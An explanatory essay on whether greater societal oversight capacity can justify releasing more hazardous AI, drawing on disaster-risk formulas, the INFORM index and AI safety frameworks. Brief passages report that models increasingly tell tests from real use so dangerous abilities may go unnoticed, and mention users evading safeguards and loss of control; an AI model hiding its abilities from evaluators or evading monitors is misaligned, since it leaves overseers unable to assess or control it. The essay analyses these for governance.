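# Can stronger oversight justify more hazardous AI? What disaster vulnerability research implies

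## What is meant by offsetting AI hazard with oversight capacity?

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and technical practices meant to keep AI from doing harm. Much of it concerns AI systems themselves, including what a model can do and whether its developer should release it. The rest concerns how well companies, regulators and emergency services can catch and deal with problems. Some proposals combine the two by making the offset claim, which is that a society with greater oversight capacity can accept the deployment of more hazardous AI systems. Oversight capacity is the ability of developers, regulators and other institutions to detect, stop, contain and repair harm from AI systems.

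People who work in disaster management, the field that deals with floods, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, use similar reasoning. They often write risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability and divided by capacity. Each of these terms has a technical meaning somewhat narrower than its everyday one.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from a list of terms in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). The report defines a **hazard** as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Floods are hazards, and so are dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, which the report classes as technological hazards. A hazard is only a potential for harm. When it occurs at a particular place and time,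 the report calls it a "hazardous event". For example, a river that can burst its banks is a hazard, and a hazardous event occurs when it floods in a particular week.

**Exposure** refers to the people, housing, infrastructure and other assets that the hazard can reach. **Vulnerability** refers to the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to harm. IFRC's *Key concepts* (2023), a draft guide from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, illustrates the difference with a picture of houses near a river. Two houses in the same flood zone, one well built and the other poorly built, are equally exposed. The poorly built house is more vulnerable because it may collapse in a flood that only leaves mud in the other. A third house outside the zone has low exposure, even if it is poorly built.

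**Coping capacity** is the ability to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources at hand. In a flood, these include boats, trained crews, shelters, hospital beds and household savings. PreventionWeb's *Capacity*, an explainer from the UN's disaster-risk office, also lists first-aid training and learning to swim. A chapter on disaster risk by the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, describes a persistent debate over whether coping happens mainly before or after the event. The narrower sense is more useful for AI. It covers the resources and institutions that absorb a shock, respond to it and recover from it once it has begun. Some of these may be well outside the flood zone, as when a neighbouring town sends its fire crews.

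The UN list has no entry for **adaptive capacity**. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines it as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences. In practice it means changing policies, infrastructure and habits over years so that later shocks do less harm. For example, a town adapts when it moves its hospital to higher ground and rewrites its building code. The IPCC chapter distinguishes adapting from coping with the example of a hurricane. A community has to cope with the aftermath, but adapting before the next hurricane can reduce how much coping that storm will require. The chapter also warns that coping repeatedly, without time to recover, can use up the resources a community needs for adapting.

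The same terms apply to an AI model that can find flaws in software. The hazard is what the model could do or enable if someone misused it or it malfunctioned. For example, a criminal with access to the model can use it to find flaws and break into computers. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first. Exposure includes every machine within an attacker's reach that runs the flawed software, and the people who depend on those machines. Geography matters much less than it does for a river, since a clinic in one country and a water company in another may run the same program. Vulnerability varies among those exposed, much as it does between the two houses. A clinic that keeps offline copies of its records can keep treating patients through an attack that would close a clinic without them.

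*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the disaster vocabulary to AI and proposes indicators for each term. For cyberattacks, its indicators of coping capacity include incident tracking and response, the availability of cybersecurity professionals, and the rate at which organisations adopt patches (software makers' fixes for known flaws). Its indicators of adaptive capacity, which concern a longer timescale, include the supply of future specialists, security standards across sectors, and "secure-by-design" initiatives, in which developers build software so that fewer flaws arise. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), uses the same definitions to assess what individual companies contribute to resilience against the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

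### From hazard to disaster

The central claim of vulnerability research is that social conditions turn a hazard into a disaster. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues argue that if there were no vulnerability, there could be no disaster, whatever the hazard. Their example is heavy rain on a hillside, which may wash away homes in both the wealthy canyons around Los Angeles and the poor settlements of Rio de Janeiro or Caracas. Few of the rich lose their homes this way, because they can pay for protective engineering. Those who do are usually insured, find other shelter more easily and go on earning. A poor household often has everything it owns on the slope, including the tools of its trade, and little or no cash in reserve, so equally heavy rain can ruin it. Why the poor live on the slope is a question about land, rent and power. The UN experts' definition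 of a disaster reflects the same idea, describing it as a serious disruption that comes from hazardous events interacting with exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

The formula puts this into symbols:

**Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability / Capacity**

The formula appears in this form in *Risk awareness and assessment*, a chapter of the UN review *Living with Risk*, which defines risk as the probability of harmful consequences, or expected losses. Hazard and vulnerability alone describe only what is wrong with a place. The chapter attributes the addition of capacity to a growing interest in people's own ability to cope, withstand and recover. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the hazard doubles the risk, doubling the capacity halves it, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Some versions, including the Red Cross one, also multiply by exposure. Applied to AI, the formula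 has a model's hazard in the numerator and a society's oversight capacity in the denominator.

### Two claims

People can draw two different conclusions from the formula. The first is that more capacity lowers risk if the hazard stays the same. If a town gets better boats and better warnings while the river stays as it is, fewer people should drown. Evidence from Bangladesh supports this. According to the IPCC chapter, flood deaths there fell dramatically despite persistent poverty, thanks to better preparedness and response and households' greater capacity to adapt. The second conclusion is the offset claim, that greater capacity makes it acceptable to increase the hazard. Someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second without contradiction, even if the formula is exactly right.

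Suppose a town lies beside a warehouse that stores a toxic chemical. In arbitrary units, the hazard is 10, the town's vulnerability is 4 and its coping capacity is 2. The town then hires a second fire crew and trains its hospital staff, which doubles its capacity to 4. The warehouse owner sees this and asks for permission to store twice as much of the chemical.

| Stage | Hazard | Vulnerability | Capacity | Risk |
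|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| After the town improves its response | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| After the owner doubles the store | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The step from the first row to the second illustrates the first claim. The owner argues from the third row that the town should agree, because risk would be no higher than it was at the start. But the town cannot decide from the table alone, since it also needs a view on how much risk is acceptable.

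Suppose it will tolerate a risk of up to 25. Then it can grant the request. Suppose instead that its limit is 15. In that case the original warehouse was already too dangerous, the new fire crew put the problem right, and the owner's plan would bring it back. Turning the formula round makes the missing piece visible. If *R\** is the highest risk the town will accept, the largest hazard it can allow is

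**Hazard = *R\** × Capacity / Vulnerability**

With a capacity of 4 and a limit of 15, the allowable hazard is 15, so the owner could expand the store by half but could not double it. The allowable hazard does rise with capacity, so that part of the offset claim is arithmetically sound. But measuring hazard, vulnerability or capacity cannot determine *R\**.

Even if the acceptable limit on risk is known, a town that has brought its risk down to 10 may want to keep it there. It hired the fire crew to make its residents safer, and it could reasonably ask what they would get in return for giving up that safety. So the offset claim needs a premise that the resulting risk is within an acceptable level and that there is good reason to let risk rise towards that level. The owner appeals to the starting point without establishing either part. That appeal treats the old risk as acceptable because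 people lived with it, but they may have had no way to reduce it.

This premise fits the term "acceptable risk", or tolerable risk, in the UN General Assembly list, which makes it depend on social, economic, political, cultural, technical and environmental conditions. According to the list, engineers start from a chosen level of tolerated harm and work out which measures they need to reach it. The list defines residual risk as the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place, and societies must maintain emergency response and recovery services to deal with it. Avoiding new or increased risk is a separate task, which the experts call prospective risk management. Response capacity in this scheme is for risk that other measures could not remove. Under the offset claim, it would also justify adding risk that a developer or regulator could have declined, which may be defensible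 but needs a separate argument.

In the software case, a country might double its incident teams and install patches in half the time. A given flaw-finding model should then do less damage there. Whether a developer may release a model that finds twice as many flaws depends on how much damage from such attacks the country is prepared to accept and what it gains from the release. Gandhi and colleagues come close to the offset claim when they suggest that a system with some offensive cyber abilities may not be as high a priority in a resilient country, but giving a system lower priority does not amount to permitting its deployment.

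### Prevention and response

"Oversight" covers both prevention and response, and the evidence from disasters applies more to one than the other. Prevention stops the harmful act. Developers test a model before release, limit who can use it, and monitor its use so that they can block an attack while somebody is still preparing it. Response begins after harm has started. Incident teams shut intruders out of a network, software makers issue patches and administrators install them, and doctors treat anyone the attack has hurt. The UN experts' definition of response also includes action directly before a disaster, which would include evacuating a valley as the river rises.

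Some activities can count as either prevention or response, depending on when they happen. An administrator who installs a patch before any attacker knows of the flaw is preventing harm, but installing it a week into a wave of break-ins is response. Monitoring can also serve both purposes, since an alert may stop an attack and the stored records may later help investigators find the victims.

The difference also affects where a safeguard belongs in the formula. Access limits and refusals mostly reduce the hazard, because they limit what an attacker can get from the model. Incident teams and medical care add to coping capacity. An assessor counts the same safeguard twice if they lower a model's hazard score because of its access limits and also include those limits in society's oversight capacity.

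Research on coping capacity largely takes the event as given. For a storm, researchers ask how many people die, how much property is lost and what affected those losses. The same questions apply directly to the response once an attack on hospital computers is under way. As in a flood, it matters whether trained people are available, whether warnings reach them and whether they have rehearsed together.

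Disaster research on prevention applies only partly to AI. Disaster specialists study preventive measures, such as the embankments, bans on building in high-risk zones and vaccination listed by the UN General Assembly, and some of what they have learned about institutions probably applies to AI. According to the UN, an early warning system needs knowledge of the risk, detection, communication and preparedness to act, and the whole system can fail if any one of these does. Similarly, an alert from an AI monitoring system is of little use unless somebody with the authority to act reads it in time. Rules on who may use a powerful model would also depend on systematic enforcement, as building codes do.

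But research on floods cannot show whether a test will reveal a dangerous ability in a model, or whether a monitor will catch someone trying to evade it. Unlike a river, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the defences. The UN definition of a hazard also excludes armed conflict, one of the clearest cases of deliberate harm. Most of the evidence for the preventive half of AI oversight therefore has to come from other fields, such as computer security, and from tests of the AI safeguards themselves.

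## Who proposes the offset, and on what grounds?

Few writers on AI governance make the offset claim outright, but several come close. Some want developers to consider how well a country could withstand an attack before deciding how much to worry about a model's abilities. Others want governments to concentrate on preparing society for dangerous AI, because they doubt that restrictions will work for long. AI companies similarly argue that they can release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards are strong enough.

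### Rating a country's readiness

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to give developers and governments a structured way to assess, country by country, the social conditions that affect how much harm an AI model does. Before a release, developers mostly test the model itself, and such tests are a limited guide to the harm it will do in a particular place. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that harm depends partly on social conditions, but assessments of those conditions are still rare.

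The framework's three groups of indicators cover vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability indicators include how heavily a country relies on digital services and, for biological attacks, the health of its population and the presence of extremist groups. Coping capacity for biological attacks includes emergency plans, specially trained medics and stocks of medicines. Some of the adaptive measures are preventive, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the makings of a dangerous virus. The framework's idea of capacity therefore includes both prevention and response, as "oversight" does.

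They come closest to the offset claim when they suggest that an AI system with some offensive cyber ability "may not attract the same risk prioritisation" in a country that is "meaningfully resilient" to cyberattacks. Conversely, they say poor resilience might lead a developer to choose different tests or make a model refuse more requests. More generally, they think the framework could help guide deployment decisions and help developers match their safeguards to how well prepared different countries are.

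This falls short of permission to deploy but could have a similar effect. A developer that worries less about cyberattacks on a well-prepared country may run fewer tests or settle for weaker safeguards, leaving more of the hazard in place. The paper offers little support for such reductions, because it has no rule for how much extra hazard a given amount of capacity would offset and no threshold for calling a country resilient. Gandhi and colleagues describe the results as a preliminary input to a broader risk assessment.

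They also acknowledge that the framework gives only a snapshot of changing conditions, and that it is hard to know which indicators matter most or how they affect one another. After trying it on Australia, they were unsure whether the country's results were good enough. They considered including loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but left it out because they found the available definitions too undeveloped for assessing a society's capacity. So even excellent results on this framework would not be evidence that a country could cope with such a failure.

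The original framework treats society's resilience as the background to a company's decisions. In August 2026, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, by Catherine Simons and colleagues, instead examined how those decisions strengthen or weaken that resilience. Its 16 indicators include how much an AI agent may do without human approval, whether somebody can halt it quickly, and whether the company repairs the harm its agents cause.

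Simons and colleagues tried this out on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where resilience matched the company's product strategy, as with security products, and weaker where a commitment might conflict with commercial interests, such as emergency shutdown, help for people harmed, and fixed limits on what the company will deploy. The trial covers only one company, and commitments missing from its public documents may still exist internally. But the trial points to a problem for the offset claim, since a developer that cites society's capacity may be doing little to build it. Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. They note that technology companies have used the term when opposing regulation, and that it can shift responsibility to the people who have to adjust.

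### Resilience in place of restriction

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader argument for preparing society. It separates measures that change what AI systems can do, or who can get them, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which the paper calls avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, which the paper calls defence. It can also keep some misleading documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful to a buyer, which the paper classes as a remedy.

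All three measures help even though the criminal still has the same model. By definition, then, adaptation supports the claim that more capacity lowers risk when the hazard stays the same. But Bernardi and colleagues go further when they discuss benefits. They note that removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists. To the extent that society can adapt, they argue, it is better placed to enjoy the benefits of such knowledge "without incurring unacceptable risks". They make a similar case for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make the models work, so that anyone can download, run and alter them.

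This is a fairly careful, conditional form of the offset claim. It refers to a limit on acceptable risk and gives a reason for wanting the more hazardous technology, so it does not rely on capacity alone. It also depends on society adapting, which can take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They call adaptation a complement to controls on AI and still recommend testing models before deployment and releasing them in stages.

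Much of the case for adaptation rests on how quickly AI capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore have to supervise more developers, and smaller ones, over time. Safeguards do not solve this problem, because some developers will not use them and users can sometimes remove or evade them.

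The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a policy aimed at the most advanced models can focus on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But a policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder to enforce every year as that ability becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

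Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its spread to everyone else. During that time, governments and companies could strengthen the computer systems of power and water suppliers, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Better forecasts and limited delays in making new capabilities widely available would lengthen the buffer. Toner therefore supports keeping the newest models private for a while.

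She asks for more capacity but does not argue that it would justify more hazardous AI. She expects the hazard to arrive whether or not society is ready, and wants society to prepare in time. She doubts that preparation will be enough if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also excludes the risk of AI systems taking control because, she argues, people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

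The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more opposed to restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that policymakers should centre policy on resilience and reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few points of control. The measures they favour include early warning systems and whistleblower protection, but also open model releases and wide access to AI for defence.

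Narayanan and Kapoor see open releases as a way to build capacity, since defenders can only use models they can get, whereas the offset claim uses existing capacity to justify a more hazardous release. They accept that open releases could make a superintelligent AI, if one ever existed, harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. They also hold that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophes lack any solid basis, so they could hardly use a formula to work out how much hazard a society can tolerate.

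Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the offset claim in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restrictions on what companies may release are harder to justify when there is a workable alternative, such as investment in resilience. Their main evidence is the history of computer security. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders adopted them and became better protected. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand in the early days of the internet, that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today, and that limiting access to advanced AI may help in the short run.

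They add that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience. This is a problem for their argument, because it means much of the capacity they recommend as an alternative to restrictions does not yet exist. A country could reasonably prefer building hospital defences to licensing AI models, but the hospitals remain exposed until the work is done. The offset claim can justify a release only if the capacity exists when the model comes out.

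The spread of AI is a good reason to build capacity, but a weaker reason to release a more hazardous model. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months, a developer that holds back delays the hazard by only three months. That may be a fair argument for release, but it would apply equally to a society with no capacity, so it is separate from the offset claim. It also does little to justify release by the first developer to reach a new capability, which can't point to a rival's model.

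The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, discusses a related difficulty with "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each addition may look acceptable by itself, but successive additions can add up to a large total. For example, ten releases that each raise risk by 5 per cent raise it by about 63 per cent altogether.

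The buffer may also be short. Toner wrote in 2025 that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good home computer only a couple of years later. In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If they are right, restrictions add little delay, but hospitals and water companies also have little time to prepare.

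### Safeguards as a condition of release

AI developers use a different sort of rule. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced AI. These typically consist of "if-then" commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy is a clear example. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections needed at each level to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This meant it could continue if the protections were adequate. Similarly, in 2025, several companies released new models with added safeguards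 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons.

This resembles the offset claim, since better protection allows the release of a more capable model. But most of the protection comes from the developer and is preventive. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses lowers the hazard but does not add to coping capacity. Under the basic rule, a developer gets no credit for a country's hospitals or incident teams. The rule also sets a minimum, so a company cannot make up for an inadequate safeguard by doing well on something else.

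At least one AI company lets easier detection offset greater severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's framework that calculates risk as likelihood × severity × observability, which gives a total between 1 and 64. The total rises as a hazard becomes harder to detect. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would produce that range, a harm with a severity of 4 that is very easy to detect (1) scores the same as an equally likely harm with a severity of 2 that is somewhat harder to detect (2). The formula is compensatory, meaning that a good score on one factor can cancel a bad score on another. This makes sense if early detection lets someone stop the harm. But some harms are easy to detect and still impossible to stop, and the lower score would be misleading for those.

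It is unclear how far any of these rules bind the companies. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary, and in February 2026 it replaced the earlier versions with a substantially different one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has main sections on risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap for safety work, and an appendix with notes on the old safety levels. The 2023 rule is therefore a better guide to the reasoning than to what Anthropic now promises.

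OpenAI's equivalent has drawn sharper criticism. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared the risks OpenAI had prioritised with a list of 24 types of AI risk, and examined what the policy's wording requires of the company and what it only allows. If the conclusion in the paper's title is right, the existence of a threshold is weak evidence that safeguards will follow.

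The rule also depends on tests that detect when a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment. The developer would then have no reason to add the extra safeguards and would release the model without them.

### Resilience as an extra layer

Bengio and colleagues instead treat society's resilience as a complement to developers' safeguards. They call the combination "defence-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that some protection remains if one layer fails. By resilience they mean a society's ability to resist a shock, keep working through it, recover and then adapt. In a cyberattack, a hospital might resist by requiring a second proof of identity at login, keep working by isolating infected machines, and recover from offline backups. Afterwards,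 it could adapt by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it.

Response capacity used in this way does not justify a more hazardous model. Suppose safeguards block nine in ten attempted attacks, and response teams contain nine in ten of those that get through. Then one attempt in a hundred does serious harm. If a developer drops the safeguards because the response teams are so good, one attempt in ten does serious harm, even though the teams perform as well as before. Anyone proposing the offset would have to explain why it is worth giving up some of the protection of having both.

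There is also little concrete evidence of how well most measures in the response layer work against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Research on disasters and health does suggest that response measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, so there is reason to invest in them.

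Funding has also been modest. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes this money is meant to support. Bengio and colleagues attribute underinvestment partly to incentives, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and AI developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create. A developer that relied on the offset claim would often depend on capacity that others had to pay for.

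Disaster research can also inform AI policy without any offset. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, use hazard, exposure and vulnerability to identify where the risks of AI come from and how to reduce them. Their companion chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), gives an example of each factor. An AI system that manages road traffic is high-risk because its failure can kill people. A system that recommends posts on a large social network may do little harm to any one user but reaches a huge number of them. A robot that cares for elderly people may be high-risk because its users are vulnerable.

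In each case one bad factor is enough to make the system high-risk, and Zanotti and colleagues do not suggest that good scores on the others would make up for it. They have no separate term for coping capacity, and count emergency plans and temporary shelters towards lower vulnerability. They point out that people can often directly reduce a hazard that comes from human activity, for example by withdrawing a dangerous technology from the market.

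They are also doubtful about measuring these factors for general-purpose AI, which has a very wide range of uses. It is easy to foresee that somebody will get round a model's safeguards and use it to write malicious software, but much harder to estimate the probability before the model is in wide use. It is similarly hard to say in advance who will be exposed and how vulnerable they will be. In a 2026 lecture, also titled *AI-Related Risk*, Schiaffonati and colleagues added that hazards can trigger or intensify one another, so the combined risk may be greater than the sum of the individual risks.

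The formula with capacity in the denominator appears in AI safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and divides by the ability to cope to account for recovery from accidents. But it calls the basic equation "notional" and explains that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. On that reading, the formula is a reminder of which factors to consider, and nobody could use it to calculate how much extra hazard a society's capacity would offset.

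## What does the hazard-over-capacity formula assume?

In the warehouse example, the town could double both its capacity and its store of chemicals without changing its risk, but only because the formula divides by capacity. Disaster specialists also use versions that subtract capacity or leave it out. How much extra hazard a better-prepared town could accept depends on the version used, so anyone who uses the formula to defend a more hazardous technology has to justify dividing by capacity.

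### Versions of the formula

The earliest of these versions has no term for capacity. Richard Olson of Florida International University traces it to a 1994 book by Blaikie, Cannon, Davis and Wisner, which gave disaster risk as hazard times vulnerability, or H × V. In the second edition, ten years later, Wisner and colleagues call this a "pseudo-equation" that is convenient for showing how the elements relate. The product is zero if either factor is zero, which fits their view that a hazard alone does not make a disaster.

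Multiplication is exactly right on one reading of the formula, in which hazard and vulnerability are both probabilities. Columbia University's *Risk of Disaster*, a teaching slide, defines hazard as the probability of a damaging natural event, and vulnerability as the probability that the event damages or destroys a given structure. Suppose a strong earthquake has a 2 per cent chance of striking in any year and would destroy a particular building one time in four. Then the yearly chance of losing the building to an earthquake is 0.5 per cent, and it doubles if strong earthquakes become twice as likely.

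The same calculation can include emergency response as the probability that rescue fails. If rescuers would fail to save the people inside half the time, the yearly chance of deaths is 0.25 per cent. But this calculation multiplies by a failure rate, whereas the formula divides by an amount of capacity. The rules of probability don't imply that a town with twice as many fire crews will fail half as often.

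The version that divides by capacity came later. *Risk awareness and assessment* gives it alongside a much weaker alternative, "function of (H and V / C)". This alternative implies that risk depends on hazard and on how vulnerability compares with capacity, but it doesn't specify how much hazard a given amount of capacity would offset. Wisner also used a version with capacity in later work, again to schematise the relationship.

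Coventry University's *Defining capacity and risk*, part of an online course on humanitarian work, subtracts capacity instead of dividing by it, giving (H × V) − C. Suppose a town with a hazard of 4, a vulnerability of 5 and a capacity of 10 doubles its capacity to 20. Under division, hazard can then double to 8 without raising risk above its original level of 2. Under subtraction, hazard can rise only to 6 before risk is back at its original level of 10.

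The answer from subtraction also depends on the units. If an assessor counted half-crews instead of crews, the same town's capacity would go from 20 to 40. Its starting risk would then be 20 − 20, or zero, and hazard could rise to 8 before risk rose above zero. Subtraction makes sense only if capacity has the same units as hazard times vulnerability, as with hospital beds and patients.

Olson's own version is H + (E × V), where E is exposure. Read literally, it gives a high risk to an uninhabited desert with frequent earthquakes. That contradicts the point of the original formula, so he probably does not mean the plus sign as arithmetic. His version has no term for capacity, but capacity affects how he classifies the outcome. In an emergency, a community has to call in off-duty responders. In a disaster, it needs outside resources, and a catastrophe leads to new or fundamentally changed response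 organisations.

The table shows how much hazard could rise under each formula after the town doubles its capacity, without pushing risk above its starting level.

| Formula | Hazard at the start | Highest hazard after capacity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| H × V | 4 | 4 |
| H × V / C | 4 | 8 |
| (H × V) − C | 4 | 6 |
| H + (E × V) | 4 | 4 |

The first and last rows would change only if the extra capacity also made people less vulnerable. A developer who wanted to justify doubling the hazard would choose the second formula, and an opponent could choose any of the others.

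### How INFORM trades hazard against capacity

The European Commission's research centre developed INFORM, an index that gives 191 countries a score for their risk of humanitarian crises, with UN agencies, donors and charities. It is the most fully worked-out numerical relative of the formula. Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017), in *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*, explain how it works. Each country gets a score from 0 to 10 for hazard and exposure together, another for vulnerability and a third for lack of coping capacity. Higher scores are always worse, so the index multiplies by the lack of capacity instead of dividing by capacity:

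**Risk = ∛(Hazard and exposure × Vulnerability × Lack of coping capacity)**

The cube root returns the product to a scale of 0 to 10 and doesn't change the order of the countries. INFORM's *Methodology*, the index's current web page, gives the same equation and states that risk is zero if any of the three scores is zero. In theory, a country with perfect coping capacity would have no risk, whatever its hazards.

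Suppose a country scores 4 for hazard and exposure, 3 for vulnerability and 6 for lack of coping capacity. Its hazard score then doubles to 8, while investment in hospitals and emergency planning halves its lack of capacity to 3. The product is 72 both before and after, so its risk score stays at 4.16. INFORM therefore allows exactly the trade that the offset claim needs. Other ways of combining the same scores show risk going up:

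| Method | Before (4, 3, 6) | After (8, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean: multiply, then take the cube root (INFORM) | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Arithmetic mean: add, then divide by three | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Geometric mean of reversed scores | 4.48 | 5.39 |
| Worst score only | 6 | 8 |

To reverse the scores, an assessor subtracts each from 10, so that high numbers mean safety, then takes the geometric mean and subtracts the result from 10. A geometric mean leans towards the lower numbers, so reversing the scores gives more weight to a country's weaknesses, whereas using the original scores would give more weight to its strengths.

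INFORM uses both approaches at different levels. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues describe reversing scores when they combine natural hazards with human ones such as armed conflict, because they want a high score on either to be enough for a high hazard score. (They also rescale the reversed scores to between 1 and 10 to avoid zeros, which would change the third row of the table to 4.46 and 5.22.) But the equation for the final score does not reverse anything, and the published results confirm this. In 2017, China scored 7.9 for natural hazards and 5.5 for human ones, and its combined hazard score was 6.9, which matches the reversed method. A plain geometric mean would have given 6.6. China's three main scores were 6.9, 2.7 and 3.7, and its overall risk was 4.1, which matches the plain geometric mean. The reversed method would have given about 4.7.

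A later audit of the index describes the final step differently. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, write that a geometric mean "implies that the dimensions are non-substitutable" and favours countries with balanced scores. If the dimensions were non-substitutable, better capacity could not make up for a higher hazard, but in the example above it does so completely. Elsewhere the audit refers to "limited compensability", which is more accurate. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides from the same research centre, also classes the geometric mean as allowing partial substitution. Preventing substitution entirely would require a different rule, such as taking the worst score.

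The claim about balance is correct when high scores are good, but in INFORM's final step high scores mean higher risk, so the effect is the opposite. The geometric mean is 0.51 lower than the arithmetic mean for the country with unbalanced scores (8, 3, 3), but only 0.17 lower for the more balanced one (4, 3, 6).

The trade also gets easier for countries that are already well prepared. If capacity is 10 minus the lack of capacity, a country that raises its capacity from 4 to 7 halves its lack of capacity, from 6 to 3, and its hazard score can double without changing its risk. A country that starts at 8 has to reach only 9 to do the same. Under H × V / C, it would have to reach 16.

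The 2024 index contains such offsets. Japan had the world's highest natural-hazard score, 8.3, but a low overall risk score of 2.3. Part of the difference may come from the conflict scores, which belong to the same dimension as natural hazards. China was rated high for hazard and exposure but low for overall risk, because it was rated very low for vulnerability and low for lack of capacity.

These results make sense for INFORM's purpose, which is to identify countries that may need international assistance. A country with good hospitals and a capable government is less likely to need it after an earthquake. But the index does not imply that more earthquakes would be acceptable there.

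Lagüera González and Smallenbroek also tested how much the results depend on technical choices by running 5,000 simulations with different weights, different ways of filling in missing data, and a smaller constant for avoiding zeros. Only 17 of the 191 countries moved to a different risk class, including China, which usually came out as medium. Japan's score was among the nine that varied most. But every simulation used some form of geometric mean, so the test cannot measure how much the results depend on letting one score offset another.

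INFORM gives its three dimensions equal weight. According to Marin-Ferrer and colleagues, weights in an index like this "express a desired trade-off between indicators". The designers therefore chose the rate at which capacity offsets hazard as part of deciding how to rank countries. They did not estimate it from what happened when countries with better hospitals faced larger hazards.

### When capacity runs out

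Even if everyone agreed on how to measure hazard and capacity, dividing the first by the second would still give a small event with modest capacity the same score as a large event with ample capacity. A simple model of a hospital shows why this is a problem.

Suppose an accident sends a random number of patients to a hospital, with an average of *h*, and the hospital has *c* spare beds. Suppose also that the number of patients follows an exponential distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones increasingly rare. The chance that patients will outnumber beds is

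**exp(−*c*/*h*)**

To find the average number of patients left without a bed, add up the chances of exceeding every level above *c*:

**∫ exp(−*x*/*h*) d*x*, from *c* to infinity = *h* × exp(−*c*/*h*)**

The first expression depends only on the ratio of beds to patients, while the second also depends on *h*. With an average of 10 patients and 30 spare beds, the hospital runs out of beds in about 5 per cent of accidents. If the average number of patients and the number of beds both double, the chance of running out is still about 5 per cent, but the expected number of patients without a bed doubles.

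| Average patients | Spare beds | Chance of running out | Expected patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 5% | 1.0 |
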